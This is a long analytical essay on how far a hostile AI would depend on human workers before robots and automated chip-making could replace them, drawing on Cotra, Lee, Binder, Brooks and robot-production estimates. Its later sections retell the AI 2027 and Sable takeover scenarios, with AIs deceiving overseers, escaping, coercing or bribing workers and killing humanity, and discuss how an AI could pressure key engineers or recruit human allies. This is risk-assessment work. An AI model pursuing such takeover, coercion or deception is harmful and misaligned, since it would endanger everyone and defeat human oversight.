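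The robots are a more serious problem. Lee points out in the conversation with Cotra that a robot may work for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. After a catastrophe there would be no factory to send it to. Suppose a robot needs two years to build another from scrap. If robots last one year, each can build only half a replacement, and the population dies out. If they last ten years, each can build five, and the population grows. Copies made from salvaged parts might also be clumsier than the originals, and then each generation would do worse than the one before.

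The AI would start with more than two robots if it had waited. Factories around the world contain over four million industrial robots, but nearly all are bolted to the floor and repeat one task. Starting with a thousand mobile robots instead of two would protect the AI from accidents, but their number would still fall to zero if they wore out faster than they could build replacements.

How long an AI could rely on salvaged chips also depends on how many chips it takes to run one capable AI. If a single GPU is enough, the world's homes and data centres already have enough GPUs to run as many AIs as would be needed. If guiding each robot takes 10,000 GPUs, salvaged chips would run out much sooner. The best models today need more than one GPU, but nobody knows how far better software could reduce the number.

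Making new chips might be easier for an AI than the present industry suggests, because companies design their supply chains to produce huge numbers of chips cheaply. An AI that needed only a few could use slower methods, such as drawing the pattern with a beam of electrons, which laboratories already do. Suppose that an electron-beam machine takes two days to draw one layer on one wafer. No company would consider using these machines in place of an EUV machine that prints 230 wafers an hour, because it would need about 11,000 of them to match its output.

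But the AI would not have to match that output. Suppose that a wafer yields 30 good GPUs and needs 60 layers. To make 1,000 GPUs a year, the AI would need about 33 wafers:

33 wafers × 60 layers × 2 days ≈ 4,000 machine-days a year

Eleven electron-beam machines could do this. At a 9% failure rate, 1,000 new GPUs a year would maintain a stock of about 11,000, so slow printing need not stop a patient AI. But it would still need robots to purify silicon, make the gases and chemicals, deposit and etch every layer, and produce memory chips, all to very fine tolerances. Electron-beam printing would avoid the need for ASML's machines but not for most of the other 1,000 steps, and no one has shown how small a complete chip industry could be.

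An AI might also do without conventional chips and robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct laboratory research towards small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells and brains show that something similar is physically possible. Lee does not rule it out, but he compares it to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet engineers are far from building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks this kind of technology could take decades, even with a lot of intelligent AI.

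This reply rests on the least evidence of all. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but have rarely worked out how difficult it would be to develop technologies like nanotechnology. If nanotechnology turned out to be easy to develop, the AI's dependence on quartz, lithography and power stations would mostly stop mattering. If it took decades of experiments, the AI would need ordinary industry, and probably people, in the meantime.

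### Control before independence

The sceptics' argument is strongest against a takeover in which everybody dies on the first day. It is much weaker against an AI that takes control first, as the Existential Risk Observatory suggests, and keeps the technicians at work until robots can replace them. The AI's dependence on people would then delay the killing but not prevent the takeover.

Technicians could still resist by striking or sabotaging machines, but some would have far more power than others. A few hundred ASML engineers might harm the AI more by stopping work than millions of people in other jobs would. The AI would therefore have strong reason to watch these engineers closely, pay them well or threaten their families. It would also have reason to automate their work first.

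Lee concluded in Understanding AI that people should keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure rather than try to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One reader went further and proposed banning robots dexterous enough to do human repair work, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another suggested a less restrictive rule that would allow repair robots to operate only under the control of someone on site, with one operator for up to ten robots. The first reader replied that inspectors could tell whether a robot had human-level dexterity much more easily than whether it had a wireless connection.

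Either rule would preserve the dependence that Richards, Fix and Heninger relied on in 2023. A third reader objected that the world would give up much of what robots could produce. That loss would grow as the robots got better, and so would the temptation for a country or company to break the rule.

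## How many people AI needs, and when it might need none

AI will depend on people until machines can do all the physical work in the AI production stack. Forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be, and one thinks it may never happen. A ban on dexterous repair robots would keep AI dependent on people for as long as the ban held.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, she defined the point at which AI would no longer depend on people. She described self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, since people were already arguing about whether Anthropic's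 Claude Opus 4.5 qualified.

The AI systems would have to do more than keep the power on. To multiply, they could at first rewrite their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build new data centres. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and survive rare disasters such as a geomagnetic storm. No AI can do anything like this today, but Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

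Cotra's definition depends on both how clever AI is and what people have built. An AI might know how to maintain a power station, but if people still did the maintenance and there were few robots, it couldn't keep the station running after those people died. Cotra doesn't expect a long delay between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it. AI companies and chip makers already automate whatever they can, and she doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

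Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it before they are self-sufficient, while they still rely on people for some physical jobs. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people do the rest, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. The AI might not be sure either, which would give people some protection, because it could only find out for certain by doing without them. But an AI already in control could run smaller tests, such as sending one region's workers home for a month.

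### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by asking how much output it would lose if they stopped working. In every major industry, the answer is still 100%. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors and harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve. Farmers would also lose well over 90% of their yields without their machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because most of the output requires both people and machines.

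An industry reaches *adequacy* once it would lose less than 100% of its output without people. A farm would reach this point when its machines could bring in any harvest on their own. An industry reaches *parity* when it would lose more output without AI than without people. A farm that would lose 70% of its harvest without AI and 60% without people is past parity, though it still relies heavily on people. An industry reaches *supremacy* when its output would rise if the people left. Chess is already there, because a human partner can only agree with the computer's moves or make them worse.

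Cotra describes supremacy as the point at which people's work no longer justifies the food they need or the overhead of dealing with them. The cook whose land could support more machines could still cook, but he had already reached this point.

Adequacy in the production stack matters most to an AI deciding whether to kill everyone. If it did so before adequacy, it would lose everything. Between adequacy and supremacy, it would lose part of its output, which it might recover by growing. After supremacy, it would lose nothing. Parity has no special importance for this decision because it compares people with AI, and the AI is not considering eliminating itself.

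Cotra expects two industries, AI research and AI production, to set the pace of automation. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and would not be shocked to learn that it was already there. Tens of thousands of AI agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years, but no company would hand over its research to test this. She expects AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would need far less practice to learn mining or chip-making, so automating AI production would mainly require building enough robots. Once AI production reached supremacy, every country would depend on an automated army, and AI systems that tried to take over could easily succeed.

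### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's timetable is much too short. In his conversation with Cotra, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20%.

Part of his reason is how slowly lunch-delivery robots have spread. Six years earlier, he had gone to George Mason University to see the robots of a company called Starship, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. As far as he can tell, the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects they spread slowly because they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, people had to look after them, and delivering lunch does not pay very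 well.

Making chips pays much better, so this example may not tell us much about chip factories. Lee's other example, Waymo, is harder to dismiss. Ten years ago, its self-driving software already handled about 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo's cars now work, and Lee still expects the company to need years to replace most taxis.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots, which companies already make by the thousand, are not very useful. Cotra thinks it is mainly because their AI is bad, in which case better AI could make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough either. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

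Lee does not think robots need perfect hands. Cheap, reliable but clumsy robots could do most jobs, he says, if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He worries at least as much about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion of them.

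Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate that growth if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that factories cut their costs predictably once production starts, but he doesn't think anyone can predict the last few per cent of a job like this. He thinks companies will usually prefer a simple machine that does 95 to 99% of the work, with a person to bring it parts and fix it, over a humanoid that does everything.

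Lee's examples come from years when robots ran on narrow software, so they are weak evidence about robots controlled by an AI that could learn a new job in an afternoon. They are better evidence about wear and cost. A clever AI could design a longer-lasting elbow motor, but it would still need a long time to test whether the motor lasts ten years.

### From tens of millions of people to a few thousand

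Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. Cotra would like someone to go through the whole production stack, work out what people and machines each do, and then track how many people could die without affecting the AI.

If AI needs 40 million people to maintain it, that is about half of one per cent of humanity. So even now, AI's need for maintenance is no reason to keep most people alive, unless they feed or teach the workers, or the workers refuse to keep working without them.

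Cotra thinks AI could eventually need only thousands of people, working among millions of robots. Lee doubts it because the jobs that need people are scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies a material that AI needs, a person has to be there when a robot gets stuck. He thinks the total would be in the tens of millions, although he later says he isn't sure whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

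Suppose that AI needs 30 million people today, and that the number falls in proportion to the work that machines take over:

| Share of the human work that machines take over | People needed at today's output | People needed at ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 900,000 | 9 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Getting down to a few thousand people would therefore take automation about as complete as the 99.99% that Waymo found so hard to reach. If Lee is right that the jobs are scattered, the number of people needed would be higher, because the same person can't work at both a Chilean mine and a Taiwanese chip factory.

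Cotra cares how many people AI needs because a takeover becomes easier as that number shrinks. Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could coerce them or find enough volunteers. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to keep something like a country running, with farms and hospitals, and its workers could strike. One that needed 3,000 could house them and their families in a single guarded town. The Spanish brought more than 12,000 men to Potosí in their first labor draft, without cameras or drones.

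A small human crew might not be safe for long either. Lee points out that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use humanoid robots even if they broke down every week and it had to keep repairing or replacing them. People would be hardest to replace while the AI needed millions of them.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate how fast the machines could multiply. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises a longer series he published the same year. He assumes that AI can do any job a remote worker can do, at a competitive cost, and argues that such an AI could also learn to operate robots. He then uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, might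 show how much electricity, ore and machining goes into it. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how this works:

| Industry | What one machine makes in a year | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
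| Machine-building | 1 new machine | 2 tonnes of steel |
| Steelmaking | 6 tonnes of steel | Only ore, which is free |

Let s be the share of machines that build other machines. The steelmakers produce exactly as much as the machine-builders use when

2s = 6(1 − s), so s = 3/4

In an economy with 100 machines, 25 make 150 tonnes of steel in a year, and the other 75 use it to build 75 new machines. If 5 old machines wear out, there are 170 at the end of the year. At that growth rate of 70% a year, the number of machines doubles about every 16 months. Any other split would leave the economy with too little steel or with more than it could use.

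Now suppose that every machine needs an operator. If there are only 100 human operators, the extra 70 machines stand idle and the economy stops growing. But suppose robots can operate the machines, and a robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine. The machine-builders can then make about 68 machines with a robot for each, instead of 75 machines without robots. The economy grows by 63% a year, slightly slower than if the machines needed no operators.

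Binder did the same calculation for about 400 American industries, using 2017 tables, and found that output could double roughly once a year. In one version he assumed a robot body would cost $30,000. If it ran day and night and replaced workers who cost $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even with robots and computing ten times as expensive, output doubled in a little over two years.

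He assumes no new science or superintelligence, and he counts the time needed to construct buildings and install equipment. When he let industries switch to existing methods that suit cheap robot labour, the doubling time fell to between four and eight months. In the basic version, the doubling time would rise to about 20 months if people consumed half the output. *The industrial explosion*, an essay by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), also concludes that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. According to Epoch AI, Binder has separately designed a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks.

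Today's economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

The tables measure what industries buy in dollars, averaged over many factories, so they cannot show that a cheap input is irreplaceable, which matters a great deal for AI. Quartz from Spruce Pine costs very little compared with the chips it helps to make, and ASML's lithography machines are a tiny part of the world's equipment. A reader of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips could be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that they are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that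 such an economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip factories at once. He added that he had not studied the problem in detail.

His growth rate weakens the hope that being useful will keep people alive. Suppose that AI production has passed adequacy and would lose half its output if everyone died. Output would take 35 years to recover at today's growth rate of around 2% a year, but only one year if it doubled annually. With annual doubling, even a 90% loss would take only a little over three years to recover. These figures assume that the economy grows as fast without people as with them, which favors the AI. An AI planning for the next thousand years might accept such a delay to be rid of people who could interfere.

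### The jobs that need hands

Binder also looked at what workers in this economy would have to do. It would have few waiters or teachers and a great many builders and machinists, so he took the occupations it would need and divided each into its tasks:

| Kind of work | Share of labour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No body needed | More than half | Keeping a factory's records |
| Operating machines | 6% | Driving a crane |
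| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge or inspecting a part |
| Manual work | 33% | Fitting a pipe |

The first group includes tasks that would no longer be necessary. For the next two groups, Binder would add sensors to existing equipment and let an AI drive it or interpret the readings. The last group is harder. About half of the manual work happens in factories, where industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people. The arms can't see or think, so engineers have to plan every movement in advance, which is expensive. An AI that could control the arms in real time would remove much of that expense. Another third or so of the manual work happens outdoors, where the ground is uneven and no two sites are alike.

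The remaining manual work, about 6% of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair. Breakdowns are unpredictable, and the broken part is often hard to reach. Binder argues that much of the difficulty is working out what has gone wrong, which an AI with human-level intelligence could do. Engineers could also redesign equipment so that a robot only has to swap a whole module. Data centres and airlines already do many repairs this way and fix the faulty part later on a bench.

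Binder guesses that a few per cent of tasks would be impossible to automate today, such as threading floppy cables through a machine or reaching into a cabinet to undo a screw that nobody can see. He doesn't think this would hold back growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks.

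That arithmetic works if displaced workers are willing to move and can learn the new jobs, but it applies only to an economy that still has people. If everyone died, the same one task in 20 could stop everything. For example, a data centre whose robots can do every job except connecting hidden cables still needs a person to do that. Binder could therefore be right that machines will multiply very quickly, and Lee could also be right that they will still need people.

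Growth would also make the old equipment less important. Suppose all new plants are designed for robots, and only those built before AGI need human workers. If the number of plants doubles every year, the old ones will make up about 3% of the total after five years. An AI might then abandon the old plants, except any that made something it could not get elsewhere.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, doesn't share Binder's confidence in simple robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather fund humanoids, so he has a stake in the question, but he has also worked on it for decades.

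Brooks argues that AI lacks data about touch. AI learned to recognise speech and images, and to write, from enormous collections of recordings, pictures and text. Engineers had already spent generations working out how to capture these in a form that preserves what people need to understand them. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and there is no standard way to record what they sense. Tesla and Figure are trying to teach their humanoid robots from videos of people at work, which Brooks thinks leave out too much.

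He describes an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish scientist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. Then the researchers numb her fingertips and she tries again. She fails several times to pick up a match, drops one, fumbles with another, and takes about four times as long.

But she does light the match, and a factory robot that took four times as long as a person over every task would get about as much done if it worked 168 hours a week instead of 40. Binder similarly argues that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two stiff fingers and no sense of touch. When a reader pointed Brooks to a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch, he replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory jobs require. He added that nobody could find the right object among several in a bag without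 either touch or sight.

Binder expects this same kind of work to resist automation the longest. The two men are also answering different questions, since Brooks is criticising companies that say their humanoids will step into existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done, while Binder wants to change it. The problem Brooks describes would be worse for an AI that kills people early, because it would be left with cabinets and connectors made for human fingers.

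Brooks's warning about falls would matter less to such an AI. A robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance, and its legs can swing out with great force if it falls, so Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. In a world without people, a falling robot could damage only itself and nearby equipment.

Robots have improved faster than Brooks's article suggested. To show how far they had to go, he cited a list of 15 tasks by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says robots managed almost all of them within three months. Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots he went to see, was using only cameras and simple grippers, with no force sensing.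 Holson admits he had badly underestimated this approach.

This is good evidence that cameras can make up for much of what a robot cannot feel. It is weaker evidence about repair work, since a robot can see all sides of a shirt but not a screw at the back of a cabinet. A video of a robot doing a task once also doesn't show that it can do the task thousands of times without breaking.

### How many robots there are

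Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

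They warn against reading much into the growth in humanoid robot production. It started from almost nothing, and humanoids cannot do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work, has grown slowly.

Even if AI's abilities leapt suddenly, building millions of robots would take time. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, and usually more than two years elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire supply of reducers, they could build about 500,000 robots a year.

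Denain and Rivière imagine that humanoid robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million of them a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that human managers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots helping to build more robots.

Suppose factories make 5 million humanoids in 2031 and double their output every year after that. The total would pass 100 million in 2035 and a billion in 2038, 8 and 11 years after the breakthrough. Lee estimates that getting from a working prototype to numbers like these would take 10 to 20 years, so he and the optimists don't disagree much about manufacturing.

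The repair problem he worries about could change this calculation a lot. If every robot lasted only a year, the number in service would reach 100 million about a year after the total made did. If robots lasted a week and nobody could repair them, reaching 100 million in service would take almost seven more years of doubling.

### What the forecasts of November 2026 change

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast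 as in the past, mostly because AI is helping. Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts cover cognitive work and give no date for robots or self-sufficiency. They would bring forward the first part of Cotra's timetable, since a company that would rather lose its human researchers than its AI has roughly reached what she calls parity in AI research. She had allowed about four years for that. If parity came in 2027 and office work was automated in 2028, Binder's build-out could begin that year, and electricity generation could double twice by about 2034. That would still leave time for self-sufficiency within Cotra's ten years, provided that robots had also learned to do the last few per cent of the work.

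Lee has less reason to change his mind. According to Cotra, he had already said that AI might well have the necessary intelligence within ten years but would lack the bodies. Brooks argues that a technology takes decades to spread enough to reshape the world's economy. Binder answers that AI workers will spread faster than cars or railways did, because they will arrive more like skilled immigrants than like a new kind of machine. That is plausible for office work, where a company only needs an internet connection, but a factory still has to build each robot, and somebody or something has to repair it.

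If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the dispute between Cotra and Lee may be settled within years. If Cotra is right that humanoid robots are limited mainly by their brains, they should quickly become useful once excellent AI controls them. If they still drop things and need weekly repairs in 2030, Lee's estimate of fifty years will look much more reasonable.

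## Takeover scenarios in which AI uses human labour first

If useful robots arrive several years after superhuman software, an AI that takes control in between will need people to do physical work. In two well-known takeover stories, people work for the AI until machines can replace them, and then everyone dies.

### Well-paid builders in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is a forecast of the next few years, told as a story with two endings. The takeover happens in the ending called "race".

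An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Training has mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks, and it cares about doing research and gaining influence but barely cares about people. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of managers and officials still votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

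Agent-5 considers a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works on gaining their trust.

| Date | What people do for the AI | Could people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Officials and executives follow its advice | Probably |
| 2028 | Displaced workers build factories on its instructions | Probably not |
| Late 2029 | A few niche industries sell to the robots, and most other people live on a generous income | No |
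| Mid-2030 | Nothing, and the AI kills them | No |

In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for enormous salaries and shares in the new businesses. Agent-5 talks them through every detail of building the factories over their phones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

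In 2029 the two countries replace their AIs with a joint successor that is supposed to serve both, but the AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves. It gives people cures for most diseases and a luxurious income, and it waits, because delay makes its victory more certain. By early 2030 its factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, decides they are too much in the way, and kills them with biological weapons. Afterwards it keeps scans of their brains and breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does.

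In this scenario, people are most useful to the AI after they have lost control of it, when they build their own replacements. They earn more than almost any workers in history, but their wages cost Agent-5 very little because it expects to own everything the money could buy. This is exploitation, since Agent-5 keeps them only because their work is worth more than their upkeep, though few of the workers on the building sites would see it that way.

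In the short summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI kills everyone once it has enough robots. In the full story, it has had enough robots for months by the time it kills people, and it does so because it wants their land. People lose their protection once the AI no longer needs their labour, but that alone does not give it a reason to kill them.

The weakest step is the speed of the robot build-up. Agent-5 reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is at least four times the rate Denain and Rivière thought factories could clearly reach by the end of 2030, and Agent-5 reaches it two years earlier. It has advantages that their estimate leaves out, such as superhuman planning and robots that help to build robots, and it converts existing factories. But if the build-up were slower, the AI would depend on millions of human builders for much longer and have to hide its intentions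 from them throughout. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves think AI research in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than in the story.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues against the final attack on the grounds that real-time genetic sequencing of viruses would make it very hard for a disease to spread across the world unnoticed, and that the advanced technology in the story would make such defences easier to install. This is a good objection to an attack in 2027, but it is weaker by 2030, when the AI has captured the governments and the media and would presumably be running the detection system as well.

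### Chosen survivors in the Sable story

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about an AI called Sable, which needs people for longer and treats them much worse. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the plot chapter by chapter.

Copies of Sable escape from the company that made it. They earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, bribe researchers and use human go-betweens for physical tasks. After some months, Sable worries most that another laboratory will build a rival AI. It wants to weaken people's control over AI development, but it still depends on their power stations and factories. It therefore causes a plague that lets it choose whom to save. Copies of Sable design the personal treatment that each patient needs, and desperate people around the world give these copies every GPU they have.

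In this scenario, an illness kills a tenth of humanity within six months, about 800 million people, including many AI researchers. So many workers are missing that all resistance to automation disappears. The illness returns a year later. By then factories are producing humanoid robots, and more robots start work as more people die. The shrinking human population works alongside them to keep the infrastructure running.

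Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to make itself more intelligent without changing its goals. It soon becomes a superintelligence and develops tiny machines that copy themselves, so it no longer needs people or the humanoid robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, and that if it did not, those people would die anyway when its industry boiled the oceans or its solar collectors destroyed the crops.

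Sable, the AI in this story, exploits some people while it eliminates others. It gives medical treatment to people who can keep a data centre running, and leaves people who might build a rival AI to die. Being useful protects individuals for three years at most, and does not protect humanity as a whole.

The hardest part to believe is that robot production grows while the workforce collapses. Covid-19 had killed roughly 0.2% of the world's population by the end of 2021, and the disruption around it contributed to a chip shortage that halted car factories. Sable's plague kills 50 times as many. Sable could manage without new chips for a while, because at a failure rate of 9% a year it would still have about three-quarters of its GPUs after three years. But humanoid robots need motors, gears and sensors from many suppliers, and each supplier would be losing staff. Sable would have to identify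 the workers those suppliers could not spare, out of tens of millions, and get treatment to all of them in time.

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path among the plausible ones. The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped to superintelligence. So the years of human labour are there partly to help readers follow the plot. *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, calls Sable's route one arbitrary route among many that end the same way.

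That defence is fair against an objection to a single detail, but weaker against the problem of dependence, which every route has to deal with. An AI that skips the years of human labour has to develop self-copying machines almost at once, and there is less evidence for that than for any other part of the scenario.

AI in Context, the video team of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story with a Sable that is more like current language models. The book's Sable has a human-like long-term memory and reasons in strings of numbers as a single mind spread over 200,000 GPUs, while the video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that more capable versions of existing technology might therefore be dangerous enough. These changes make the escape easier to believe, but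 they don't affect whether the robot factories could keep running.

### When an AI tells people what to do

Agent-5's building sites are an example of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on moment-to-moment instructions from an AI. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be the first of three stages in the growth of an automated economy, followed by robot factories and eventually microscopic machines. Human labour comes first because AI can direct people with better software alone, without the better robots needed to replace them.

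Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch what each of them did and give advice as they worked. It could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories, and coordinate people in many places working on the same complicated project. Many office workers would move into manual jobs, because AI would by then do the thinking better and more cheaply.

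Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect on physical output by multiplying three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Individual workers become more productive | About 2 times |
| Firms plan and organise their work better | About 3 times |
| More people do manual work | About 2 times |

The product of the three figures is 12, which the essay rounds to roughly 10. An economy growing at 2% a year would need about 116 years to grow tenfold. The first figure draws on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second comes from a comparison in which top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The essay says the third "could easily" happen, and it describes itself as a rough research note.

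Ten is probably too high. The best firms presumably do well partly because they hire the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. Twice as many workers also won't produce twice as much with the same machines. In the formula that Barnett used for wages, suppose that labour has an exponent of 0.6. Doubling both the number of workers and what each can do gives four times as much labour, and better organisation triples the output from it:

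3 × 4^0.6 ≈ 6.9

If better organisation only doubled output once the overlap was removed, total output would be about 4.6 times its starting level. That would still be a very large increase, and an AI could achieve it before it had any robots.

The effect on workers is mixed. Physical labour would be scarce compared with AI advice, so employers would compete for people willing to do it. Yet AI instructions would also make workers more interchangeable. A technician in Taiwan is hard to replace today because of his tacit knowledge, but a newcomer could take over his job if an AI had that knowledge and could pass it on through an earpiece. The recordings that help workers could also help to train the robots that replace them, although, as Brooks would point out, cameras do not record the sense of touch.

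### Reasons to work for an AI

Agent-5 and Sable are more intelligent than anyone alive, but an AI might not need to be that intelligent to recruit people. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagines AI systems that can do what a skilled person can do with a computer and an internet connection. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He asks what would happen if all these copies tried to overthrow humanity, and leaves their motives for later essays.

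Because the copies would have no bodies and people could unplug the servers, Karnofsky expects them to look for human allies who could own property and house servers for them. They might deceive these people, blackmail them, or sincerely promise to treat them better once AI was in charge. Meanwhile, most of the copies would do their jobs and behave well, much as people who hate their government may stay quiet until they see a real chance of winning.

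In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman argued that an AI could combine threats with attractive offers to both governments and individuals, and that people could supply physical labour until the AI had enough robots.

Conquerors have often relied on local helpers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, which had good reason to join him after generations of war with the Aztecs. The Spanish crown rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges that lasted into the nineteenth century, but Spain also continued to need them, as soldiers and later as settlers on its northern frontier. An AI that promises its human allies similar rewards may need them only until robots can do their work, and nobody could then make it keep its promise.

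How much people can bargain depends on why they are working. People working under threat at least know there is something to resist, and people working for a promised reward can ask for part of it in advance. High pay makes workers reluctant to risk their jobs, as on Agent-5's building sites. People who don't know what their work is for are in the weakest position, because they see no reason to withhold their labour. Sable, for example, gets its robot factories because frightened people believe that automation will save them.

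### A marketplace where AI agents can hire people

AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks, though very few people make a living from such work. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets people advertise themselves for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. Customers can choose a worker themselves or let an AI agent choose.

RentAHuman has attracted many people looking for work. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* quotes the platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as claiming 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. The platform reported 776,000 sign-ups in July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no figure for completed work.

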